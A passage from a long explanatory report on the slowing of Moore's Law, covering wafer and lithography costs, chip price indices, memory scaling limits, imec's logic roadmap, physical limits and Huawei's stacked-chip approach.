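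SemiAnalysis estimated that going from 5 to 3 nanometres increased density by about 56% and cost by 35%, making each transistor 13% cheaper. It called this the poorest result for a major node in over fifty years. TechSpot reports that a 28-nanometre wafer cost roughly $3,000 in 2014 and that some observers think the cost per transistor has stagnated since then.

New nodes no longer make transistors much cheaper, as they once did, but customers still have reasons to buy the latest one. A 2-nanometre chip should use 25 to 30% less power than a 3-nanometre chip at the same speed, and the owner of a large data centre or a phone maker may be willing to pay more per transistor for that.

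Foundries are now raising wafer prices even on unchanged nodes, which raises the cost of each transistor by the same percentage. In July 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC would charge 5 to 10% more from the start of 2027, for old nodes as well as new ones. Customers who order more high-performance chips than they had forecast would pay a further 10 to 15%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026). TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that by November, foundries were telling Taiwanese chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%.

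However, these increases are poor evidence about technical limits, because a foundry's price includes its profit, and demand for AI chips has left manufacturers short of capacity. In *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, Shilov reports a rumour that the next node after 2 nanometres will cost 50% more per wafer. At that price, density would have to rise by 50% just to keep the cost per transistor the same.

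### Machines, factories and researchers

Part of the increase comes from manufacturing. A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers and prints a pattern for most of them. If the lines in a layer are too close together for the machine to print at once, the factory splits the pattern between two masks and prints them in turn. This method, called double patterning, roughly doubles the work on that layer and makes misalignment more likely.

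EUV lithography avoided much of this by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. But even EUV needs more steps as features shrink, and according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC may have to use double patterning with EUV at its 2-nanometre node.

The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines. A standard one costs €170 million to €200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and a High-NA machine, whose optics can print finer lines, costs about €350 million. ASML's sales suggest the standard price has risen. Its *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines sold in 2025, four of them High-NA, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion. If the High-NA machines cost €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €230 million.

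A more expensive machine does not necessarily make each wafer more expensive. ASML said on an earnings call that its newer model prints 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the older one, and that the price rose to match (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*). A €230 million machine running at 220 wafers an hour, 70% of the time for five years, would make 6.7 million exposures. Its purchase price would come to about €34 per exposure, or €680 for a wafer that needs twenty. That is a small part of the wafer's $30,000 price, which also includes the foundry's profit.

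Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. TechSpot reported an estimate by the consulting firm IBS that a 2-nanometre factory producing 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, roughly $8 billion (40%) more than a 3-nanometre one. TSMC was due to start mass production at 2 nanometres at the end of 2025, about three years after its 3-nanometre node. A 40% rise in three years means prices double about every six years, so on these estimates they are rising more slowly than Rock's law predicts.

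A $28 billion factory running at full capacity produces three million wafers over five years, so the factory alone costs about $9,300 per wafer. For a $20 billion factory of the same capacity, the figure is about $6,700. Either figure doubles if the factory runs at half capacity, so only companies with enormous orders can afford to build one.

This has driven most companies out. In August 2018 the American foundry GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre node because most of its customers had no plans to use it. Its chief executive said that demand for 14- and 16-nanometre chips was half that for 28-nanometre chips, and might halve again at 7. The decision left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies developing the most advanced nodes for processors.

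Research has also become more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, which means research effort doubled about every ten years. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so part of the increase is spending on equipment.

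This can continue as long as sales grow at least as fast as research costs, as they do at the moment. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, but its sales grew by 16%. The economic case for an early end to Moore's Law assumes that customers will eventually refuse to pay for the next factory. In 2026, with AI companies competing for wafers, that refusal looks further away than it did when GlobalFoundries gave up.

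### What chip prices show

If transistors had kept getting cheaper at the old rate, competition should have forced chipmakers to pass most of the savings on to buyers. Flamm therefore looked at prices for several kinds of chip and found that the decline had slowed markedly for all of them. The foundry figures come from *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2017) and stop in 2010, so they don't cover the years since 2012.

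| Product | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM (computers' main memory), Korean export prices | −37.9% (2005–11) | +2.3% (2011–16) |
| Flash memory (storage), Korean export prices | −26.9% (2005–11) | −12.7% (2011–16) |
| Foundry wafers, adjusted for quality | −16.1% (2004–05) | −8.1% (2009–10) |
| Intel desktop processors, adjusted for quality | −49.6% (2001–04) | −3.5% (2010–14) |

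The figures for Intel need some explanation, because a processor sold in 2014 is a different product from one sold in 2001. Flamm collected Intel's list prices for nearly two decades and used a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product and then removes the effect of changing features:

log(price) = time effect + b₁ × feature₁ + b₂ × feature₂ + …

The features included clock speed, the number of cores, on-chip memory and power use. The time effect is the change in price when all the features stay the same. Flamm estimated it for each pair of neighbouring months in the data and chained the results together.

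Quality-adjusted prices fell by only 9.6% a year from early 2004 to early 2006, then by 35.4% a year until 2009, when Intel was replacing most of its range to answer competition from AMD. Prices therefore depend partly on competition, and slower price declines do not necessarily mean slower progress in manufacturing. However, Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were typically replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four, as one would expect if new processors offered less of an improvement.

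### The dispute over Intel's prices

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that much of the slowdown in the fall of Intel's prices is an illusion. They were responding mainly to the official American price index, which follows the price of each model over time. This works if the manufacturer cuts the price of old models when better ones come out, as Intel used to do. Every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those introduced after 2009 did.

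Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later releases one that is 50% faster at the same price. If it cuts the old chip's price to $200, the index falls by a third. If it keeps the old chip at $300, the index doesn't change, although buyers get the same improvement in both cases.

Byrne and colleagues built their own hedonic index to avoid this problem. They used only prices from a model's first year on sale and measured quality only by the model's score on standard performance tests. Their index fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by 6% a year. At those rates, the same performance would cost 11% of its original price after four years on their index and 78% on the official one.

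Flamm mainly objects to using a test score as the only measure of quality. Buyers will pay for features such as low power use and built-in graphics, which do not raise the score, and features also affect what a chip costs to make. In a simulation with invented data, Flamm set the true price decline at $10, but an index based on speed alone put it at $75. Flamm also reports that when the researchers Sawyer and So, using real prices, added chip features to an index like that of Byrne and colleagues, the price declines became much smaller.

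Flamm also compared list prices with the retail prices of 163 Intel processors to check whether list prices had become misleading. If Intel had begun giving large hidden discounts on older chips after 2006, retail prices should have drifted away from list prices, but they did not. This is useful evidence that list prices remained reliable up to 2010, when the retail data end, but the two sides disagree most about the years after that.

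Flamm's index also has a problem in those years. It gives every family of chip designs a separate price level, which absorbs any extra value a new family offers. The measured trend therefore comes almost entirely from families that were on sale in both of the months being compared. If Intel doesn't change the prices of those chips, the index barely moves, however good the new family is. Byrne and colleagues found a very similar fault in the official index.

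A cruder calculation, which uses neither method, divides the price of processors by their speed and ignores their other features. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced processors fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing. Average performance rose by 29% a year after 2004 on tests that use several cores, while Flamm finds about 17% a year on ordinary single programs. Price divided by performance therefore fell by roughly 24 to 31% a year.

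Even so, the value Intel's customers got for their money was probably improving much faster than the official index implied. But it was improving more slowly than around 2000, when prices on Flamm's index were falling by 50 to 70% a year.

Intel was deliberately raising its profit margins from about 2010, so its costs may have fallen faster than its prices. The evidence above therefore doesn't establish what its transistors cost to make.

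### Memory inside the processor

Memory cells have slowed in their shrinking more clearly than anything else on a chip. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is on the same chip as the logic circuits. An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually in six transistors, and a small cell works only if its transistors are closely matched. Random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink, and a processor has so many cells that even a tiny failure rate per cell is too high.

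In the transistors of the 2010s and early 2020s, current flows through upright ridges of silicon called fins. Designers also shrank logic circuits by using fewer fins per transistor, but they could not do this with the densest SRAM cells, whose transistors already had only one fin each.

The SRAM cell in N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, is the same size as in the 5-nanometre node, according to SemiAnalysis. If half of a chip's area is SRAM and half is logic, and only the logic becomes 56% denser, the chip shrinks to 0.5 + 0.5/1.56 = 82% of its former area. With wafers 35% more expensive, each logic transistor costs 13% less, but the whole chip costs 1.35 × 0.82 = 1.11 times as much to make.

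SRAM cells went one generation without shrinking, but they may still have some room to get smaller, because TSMC's 2-nanometre transistors replace the fins with flat sheets whose width designers can vary.

### Main memory

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which Robert Dennard invented at IBM six years before the paper on scaling. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. The transistor can shrink, but the capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect it reliably, which takes large plates or thin insulation between them. The insulation is already so thin that charge leaks through it, so manufacturers have to preserve the plate area by building the capacitor as a tall, narrow cylinder. To halve the area it takes up on the chip, they have to make it 1.4 times narrower and 1.4 times taller, which doubles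 the ratio of height to width. Each step makes the cylinder harder to etch and more likely to lean into its neighbour.

On the Korean export index, DRAM prices fell about 96% in the seven years to the end of 2011, then rose 12% over the next five. By then, Micron, the largest American memory maker, was regularly telling investors that scaling limits were slowing its technological progress. Manufacturers have since gone through six generations, all in a "10-nanometre class", and they now need EUV machines too, as heise online reports.

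Prices alone would be weak evidence for a technical limit. Between 1985 and 1995, trade disputes slowed the fall in DRAM prices to about 17 to 25% a year, and afterwards prices fell by 46% a year. By 2011 only three companies made most of the world's DRAM, which may also have kept prices up. The Korean index is also poorly documented, and may miss some of the savings when buyers move to larger chips. But the capacitor does pose a physical problem, and manufacturers' own statements also suggest a technical limit.

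Flash memory keeps files when the power is off. When its makers found that shrinking the cells further was no longer worthwhile, they stacked them in layers. Flash prices kept falling after 2011, but at about half the earlier rate or less. DRAM is harder to stack because each cell needs a bulky capacitor.

The price rises of 2025 and 2026 come instead from a shortage. Memory makers have raised prices fivefold since 2025 because they can't produce as much as AI companies want to buy, according to Sims in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of many of its devices and blamed the cost of memory and storage, MacRumors reports. A shortage like this raises the makers' profits without changing what a chip costs to produce, and prices should fall when supply catches up.

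The technical limit probably makes the shortage last longer, though. When a new generation doubled the bits on a wafer every few years, manufacturers could greatly increase supply from existing factories. Now they mostly have to build new factories to add supply, and some suppliers expect DRAM to stay scarce into the 2030s.

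## The 2-nanometre generation and the roadmap to the 2040s

Memory has almost stopped shrinking, but logic transistors still get smaller at every node. The best chips of late 2026 belong to a generation sold as "2 nanometre". The Belgian research institute imec, which develops future nodes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML, has a roadmap that runs to 2041. If everything on it works, logic will be a little over three times as dense in 2038 as in 2026, compared with 64 times as dense if density doubled every two years.

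### The dimensions behind the name

TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, is in high-volume production, while Samsung's SF2 still loses 40 to 50% of its chips to defects, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*. Intel calls its version 18A, where A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. By November 2026, Intel had been producing 18A chips for twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*.

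No part of these transistors is 2 nanometres long. Engineers describe a process by its gate pitch, the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next, and its metal pitch, the same distance for the narrowest wires. They also need the cell height. Designers assemble circuits from small ready-made blocks called standard cells, which sit in rows, and the cell height is the height of a row. As Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains, gate pitch and cell height together give the basic unit of area:

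transistor density ∝ 1 / (gate pitch × cell height)

Imec assumes a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres and a cell height of about 132 nanometres for a typical 2-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) gives the metal pitch as 22 nanometres. Intel's actual process has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres in its densest version. TSMC had already reached a gate pitch of 45 nanometres at its 3-nanometre node.

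The names of process generations greatly exaggerate the progress between them. TSMC's 7-nanometre process had a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 240 nanometres, which multiply to an area of 13,680 square nanometres. The equivalent area in imec's typical 2-nanometre process is 6,336 square nanometres, smaller by a factor of 2.2. If the names were real lengths, it would be smaller by a factor of 12.

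TechInsights puts TSMC's N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre, Intel's 18A at 238 million and Samsung's SF2 at 231 million, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. These are estimates for the densest logic cells. The analysts wrote on SemiWiki that TSMC and Samsung had stated their density improvements, but that they had to estimate Intel's pitches themselves. The result also depends heavily on the assumed mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

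Two Chinese examples show that a single number is not enough to compare chip technologies. According to Centrum.cz's *CEO Intelu*, the foundry SMIC's N+3 process, roughly equivalent to a 5- or 6-nanometre node, has a metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres, tighter than the 36 of Intel's 18A, but fits only 113 million transistors per square millimetre. 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro reaches 238 million, the same as 18A. Huawei did this by folding the logic into stacked layers, so its transistors need not be as small as Intel's.

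### From flat transistors to wrapped sheets

A transistor's current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. Until about 2012 the leading chips used planar transistors, in which the channel lies flat and the gate covers only its top. As engineers shortened the channel, the source and drain came close enough together to influence it, and current leaked through the silicon furthest from the gate even when the transistor was off.

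A common approximation shows what helps. The influence of the source and drain fades over a distance

λ = √(3 × tₛ × tᵢ / n)

where tₛ is the thickness of the silicon, tᵢ the thickness of the insulation under the gate, and n the number of sides that the gate covers. (The 3 is the ratio of the electrical permittivities of silicon and silicon dioxide.) The gate keeps control if the channel is roughly six times as long as λ. With 5 nanometres of silicon and 1 nanometre of insulation, the shortest workable channel is 23 nanometres for a gate on one side, 13 for three sides and 12 for four. Ordinary planar transistors did worse than this, because nothing limited the depth of the silicon under them.

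Intel introduced fins at its 22-nanometre node in 2012, and other manufacturers followed. The channel became an upright ridge with the gate on its top and both sides, which cut leakage and let designers lower the voltage somewhat. The fin also gave more current from the same floor area, since a fin 50 nanometres tall and 6 wide has 106 nanometres of surface under the gate.

But fin height is limited, and fins interfere with each other if they are too close together. Each transistor must also have a whole number of fins, so going from two to one halves its current.

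In 2-nanometre chips, the channel is instead a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each of them. Samsung was the first to use this design, in its 3-nanometre process of 2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*. By the formula, the fourth side shortens the channel by only 13%. The greater benefit may be that designers can make the sheets wide for more current or narrow to save power.

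The next design on the roadmap is the CFET. Every logic circuit needs two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite gate voltages. They currently sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET puts one on top of the other. In Intel's experiments, this reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50%, which means 1.4 to 2 times the density, or at most one doubling from stacking the pair once.

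Engineers can build a CFET in one sequence of steps, carving both transistors out of a single tall stack, or make the two layers separately and bond them. imec expects the first method to reach factories sooner, because bonding distorts the wafer and makes the connections hard to align. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that a new way of contacting the lower transistor from the back of the wafer increased its current fivefold and raised the share of lower transistors that worked from 45% to 85%.

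That is good progress but still a long way from a product. If 85% of such transistors work, a circuit that needs 20 of them would work about 4% of the time. *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* (聯合新聞網) reports that TSMC has built test circuits with about 1,000 transistors. *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs* (LaPedus, 2024) warns that CFETs may never reach production if engineers can't solve the technical and cost problems.

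### The physical limits

The best-known limit is tunnelling from source to drain. An electron can appear on the far side of an energy barrier that it is too weak to cross, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the length of the channel, L:

tunnelling ∝ e^(−2κL)

Here κ depends on the height of the barrier and on the electron's effective mass, which is the mass it appears to have inside the material. For a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass one fifth that of a free electron, 2κ is about 2.5 per nanometre. Shortening the channel by one nanometre then lets about twelve times as many electrons tunnel through, and shortening it from 10 nanometres to 5 lets almost 300,000 times as many through. At around 5 nanometres, tunnelling causes as much leakage as heat does by carrying electrons over the barrier. Real barriers are thinner near the top, so tunnelling becomes a problem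 in longer channels than this, somewhere below 10 nanometres.

But according to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, channels that short won't be needed until the A2 node, due around 2041. So tunnelling between source and drain explains why silicon transistors can't shrink forever, but not why progress is slow now.

Thin silicon causes problems sooner. The formula for λ implies that a shorter channel must also be thinner, and in very thin silicon the electrons often collide with the rough surfaces. This reduces their mobility, which measures how easily they move in an electric field, so the transistor carries less current when it is on. In theory, once roughness dominates, mobility is proportional to the sixth power of the thickness, so making a channel 10% thinner reduces mobility by almost half.

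Molybdenum disulfide and related compounds avoid this because their crystals naturally form in layers about 0.7 nanometres thick, and electrons still move fairly well through a single layer. Replacing 5 nanometres of silicon with 0.7 nanometres of such a material would shorten λ by a factor of about 2.7, other things being equal.

The same flatness makes these materials hard to work with. Their surfaces have no free bonds for the gate's insulation to attach to. Manufacturers normally adjust silicon's conductivity by replacing some of its atoms, but in a layer this thin, that badly impedes the current. No known layered material makes good transistors of both types, so factories would need two materials. The layers grow best at around 1,000 °C, which is too hot for a wafer that already carries circuits, so imec grows them elsewhere and transfers them to the wafer.

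In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC reported making both n-type and p-type transistors from 2D materials on a full-size wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec, ASML and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors at 50nm pitch*. A 50-nanometre pitch is close to that of today's silicon gates. The result makes a switch to 2D materials in the 2040s more believable, though the hard part will be making billions of these transistors work on every chip.

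The rising resistance of shrinking wires is already a problem. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so making it k times narrower and k times thinner multiplies the resistance of a given length by k². Shrinking the metal pitch from 22 to 14 nanometres raises resistance about 2.5-fold. The increase is even larger in copper this narrow, because electrons hit the sides of the wire before travelling the roughly 40 nanometres they usually cover between collisions. In the roadmap, metal pitch stops shrinking at 12 to 16 nanometres.

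In older chips, power reaches the transistors through more than 15 layers of wiring that also carry signals. Intel's 18A process relieves the crowding by delivering power from the back of the wafer, over a much shorter path. According to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*, removing the power rails from the front can shrink a cell from six wire tracks to five or fewer and lets the remaining wires sit further apart. This one-time gain lets 18A have wider wire spacing than SMIC's N+3 and still hold twice as many transistors.

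Heat limits how much of the extra density is useful, because voltages have barely fallen since the mid-2000s. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, power per unit area rises with the density of transistors times the capacitance of each. Tripling the density by ordinary shrinking also reduces each transistor's capacitance, so power per unit area rises by a factor of only about 1.7. When engineers stack transistors instead, capacitance falls less and the lower layer is harder to cool.

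Heat per unit area looks manageable at the next node. TSMC promises that A14, the successor to N2, will use up to 30% less power at the same speed. With 20% more logic in the same area, heat per unit area would be as low as 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times that of N2. But customers who want faster chips will use up some of that saving.

Smaller transistors also differ more from one another. If a part contains an average of 100 atoms of an added material, the number typically varies by 10%, and if it contains 25, by 20%. A transistor whose threshold voltage is 100 millivolts too low leaks about ten times as much as intended. The sheets are so close together that engineers can no longer tune the threshold by varying the thickness of the metal between them, so imec adds lanthanum atoms to the insulation. This lowered the threshold by about 30 millivolts in its test on a CFET structure. Random variation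 must be well below 30 millivolts for this adjustment to be useful.

Finally, the printing machine has to resolve the pattern. The narrowest line it can print is

line width = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. With EUV's 13.5-nanometre light, standard machines, which have an NA of 0.33, print lines of 13 nanometres, so k₁ is about 0.32. High-NA machines, with 0.55, reach 8 nanometres. At the same k₁, the proposed Hyper-NA machines, with 0.75, would reach about 6.

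Each line needs a gap of equal width beside it, so the pitch is twice the line width. The smallest pitch in a single print is therefore 26 nanometres for standard EUV, 16 for High-NA and 12 for Hyper-NA. A metal pitch of 22 nanometres already needs a second mask with standard EUV. In October 2025, TrendForce's *imec Achieves Single-Patterning High-NA EUV Milestones* (2025) reported that imec had printed a pitch of 20 nanometres in a single print with High-NA. The roadmap's final metal pitch of 12 to 16 nanometres is about what High-NA and Hyper-NA can print without a second mask.

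A High-NA exposure covers only half the area of a standard EUV exposure, because the optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A chip the size of Nvidia's 800-square-millimetre dies would need two exposures joined with great precision. Intel accepted the first commercial High-NA machine in December 2025 and plans to use the technology for 14A, due in mass production in 2028. TSMC does not plan to use it for A14.

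### The energy floor

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less, but ordinary logic circuits erase information all the time.

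Today's transistors use far more energy than this limit. Suppose a transistor and a short wire have a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and run at 0.7 volts. Charging and discharging them takes C × V², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is 17,000 times the Landauer limit.

Chips can't close that whole gap, because they also have to be reliable. The probability that heat flips a bit is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the bit's energy barrier. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. To keep errors to about one a year, E has to be at least 63 kT, or roughly 90 times the Landauer limit. That reduces the room for improvement from 17,000-fold to about 190-fold.

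A more careful estimate gives a similar result, though the agreement is partly luck because the capacitance above is a guess. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the minimum energy for switching, wires and leakage. Their central estimate for the best possible conventional chip was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. Reaching that limit would take 7.6 doublings in efficiency, or about 20 years at the rate Koomey and Naffziger found after 2000 of one doubling every 2.6 years. Chips would therefore reach it in the early 2040s.

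### imec's roadmap and its pace

Combining the pitches and cell heights on imec's 2026 roadmap gives the density of each node relative to today's:

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 | 1.5 |
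| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 | 3.2 |

Gates stop moving closer together around 2030, and almost all later density gains come from shorter cells. Density rises by a factor of 3.2 over the twelve years to 2038, which is one doubling about every seven years.

TSMC's own plans are slower still. It promises that A14, due roughly three years after N2, will have about 20% more logic density. At that rate, density doubles every 3 / log₂ 1.2 years, or about every 11 years. A13, a shrunken version of A14 due in 2029, saves another 6% of area, which leaves the pace almost unchanged.

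TSMC's 20% is also close to the 22% in the table, so multiplying pitch by height seems to be a fair guide to density. It leaves out gains from better layouts and from stacking whole circuits, which could improve on these figures. It also leaves out cost. If density grows by 20% in three years, the cost per transistor stops falling once wafer prices rise by 6% a year, and TSMC reportedly plans increases of 5 to 10% for 2027.

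The dates are less certain than the dimensions. IEEE Spectrum reported that imec expects CFETs around 2033 and channels made of layered materials closer to 2041. In September 2026 imec wrote that CFETs would most likely arrive "from A7 onwards", but that some chipmakers might keep using sheets at that node. 凤凰网 reports that in November imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said commercial CFETs would have to wait for the 0.5-nanometre generation in 2036. This need not delay the other nodes if sheets still work at A7. IBM is more optimistic. It presented a stacked 0.7-nanometre design in June 2026 and said production could begin within five years. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production.

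### Is Moore's Law over?

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the prices of new graphics cards by saying that Moore's Law was dead because wafers had become so much more expensive. A week later Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said that the law was alive and well and promised a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, up from about 100 billion. Both had a commercial interest in what they said, since Huang had to justify high prices and Gelsinger wanted customers for Intel's factories.

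Huang and Gelsinger were also talking about different quantities, Huang about the cost of a transistor and Gelsinger about the number of transistors in a package, which may hold many chips. Even Gelsinger's target amounts to a doubling only every 2.4 years, and in late 2023 he conceded that the real pace was closer to three years.

The argument that Moore's Law is over relies on its full definition, which requires a doubling about every two years at little or no extra cost. The density of Nvidia's chips grew 3.2-fold between Ampere in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, which is a doubling every three and a half years. The cost per transistor has roughly stopped falling. The MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that Moore's Law was over, after Intel had taken five years to get from one node to the next. Brooks's analogy of a pile of sand supports the same conclusion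 on physical grounds, since nobody can keep halving a pile once only a few grains are left.

Those who think Moore's Law continues point out that engineers have never relied on shrinking alone. In the same MIT Technology Review article, Jim Keller, then head of silicon engineering at Intel, counted more than a hundred variables behind Moore's Law, each with its own limit, so progress in some can make up for stagnation in others. In Moore's own 1975 breakdown, finer features accounted for less than a third of the growth. Stacked transistors and power delivered from the back of the wafer are recent examples of progress by other means. The number of transistors in Nvidia's largest processors also quadrupled between 2022 and 2026, on schedule.

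Keller also projected transistor counts for the following decade, multiplying 65 billion by 32 to get about two trillion by 2030. He assumed that density would double every two years, which would have meant an eightfold increase by 2026, but Nvidia achieved a 3.2-fold increase. Keller was right that there were many ways to make progress, but together they have not matched the old rate.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a slower law that allows stacking, extra silicon and higher prices should still be called Moore's Law. eeNews Europe's *Imec charts path beyond 1nm* reports that imec's former chief executive said in 2022 that the institute was convinced Moore's Law would not stop. Yet imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* accepts that the end may be near "in its classic sense" and that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper. Huang could agree with both of those points, and he has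 the better case if the law is given its full definition.

### Predictions of the end

The strongest reason to doubt that conclusion is that similar ones have often been wrong. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead at Caltech calculated that physical effects, mainly the breakdown of the gate's insulation, would limit chips to between 10 and 100 million transistors per square centimetre. N2 has 31 billion in the same area. In 1999 the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in *Science* that the industry had no known solutions for several problems it would meet below 100 nanometres. In 2013 Robert Colwell, once Intel's chief processor architect, expected Moore's Law to end between 2020 and 2022. The industry's own 2015 roadmap showed shrinking ending by 2021.

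These forecasters usually identified a real obstacle but underestimated the ways around it. The gate's insulation, for example, did become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium-based material that works at a greater thickness, and transistors kept shrinking.

This record is a reason for caution about naming a year in which shrinking will stop, but it is weaker evidence that the old pace will return. Earlier pessimists disputed industry plans that projected a doubling every two years, whereas imec's current plan projects fewer than two doublings in twelve years. To get back on the two-year schedule by 2038, engineers would have to beat that plan by a factor of about 20.

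Optimists have a poor record too. Intel never sold its 10-gigahertz processor, and the industry never adopted the 450-millimetre wafer. imec also keeps pushing back the dates on its roadmaps. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* notes that the A3 node moved from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year. In 2022 imec still expected a new node every two to two and a half years and put A2 in 2036, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. A2 is now due in 2041, which makes it fifteen years away, one year more than in 2022.

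## Faster computing without smaller transistors

When transistors stop shrinking, engineers can still speed up computers by shortening the wires between transistors, building processors for particular tasks or improving the programs. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, already has to rely on these methods. US export controls have cut it off from EUV machines and the foundries that use them, so its transistors are several generations behind Apple's.

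### Huawei's Tau scaling

In May 2026 He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, proposed a successor to Moore's Law called the Tau scaling law. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that smaller transistors were only useful because they made computers respond faster, so the industry should try to reduce the delay itself. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for this delay, which ranges from the trillionth of a second a transistor takes to switch to the second a data centre takes to answer. The law is a target for reducing the delay, by a factor of about 1.3 a year in phones, a rate He Tingbo takes from Huawei's own experience.

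For a wire, the delay is roughly

τ = R × C

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. A high resistance makes the charge flow more slowly, and a high capacitance means that more charge has to flow. Both are proportional to the wire's length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. Making a wire 30% shorter cuts its delay to 0.7² = 49%. (Designers break long wires into pieces with amplifiers between them, which makes the delay proportional to length, so there the saving is nearer 30%.) The energy needed to send a signal depends on C alone, so it falls by 30% as well.

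Huawei shortens the wires with a method it calls LogicFolding, which spreads a circuit over two stacked layers. If a square circuit is one millimetre on a side, each layer needs only half the area, so its side is 1/√2, or 0.71 millimetres. A wire that crossed the whole circuit becomes 29% shorter. Huawei reports a reduction of about 30% on one processor core, close to this estimate.

Huawei makes the layers on two separate wafers and bonds them face to face, so that copper pads on one fuse with copper pads on the other. A CFET, by contrast, stacks the two types of transistor within a single circuit. Huawei's pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, which gives about 50 million vertical connections, according to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026). In some of the most advanced chips from other companies, the pads are about 10 micrometres apart. The top wires on each of Huawei's wafers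 are only 0.72 micrometres apart. If the pads are much sparser than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, which adds back some of the length that folding removed.

The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in phones in September. Huawei's papers call it the Kirin 2026. Huawei puts the chip's density at 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its flat predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. (He Tingbo gives the increase as 55%, slightly more than these figures imply.) According to the July revision of the first paper, the chip needs 41% less power for the same performance on the same process node (Deng, 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*).

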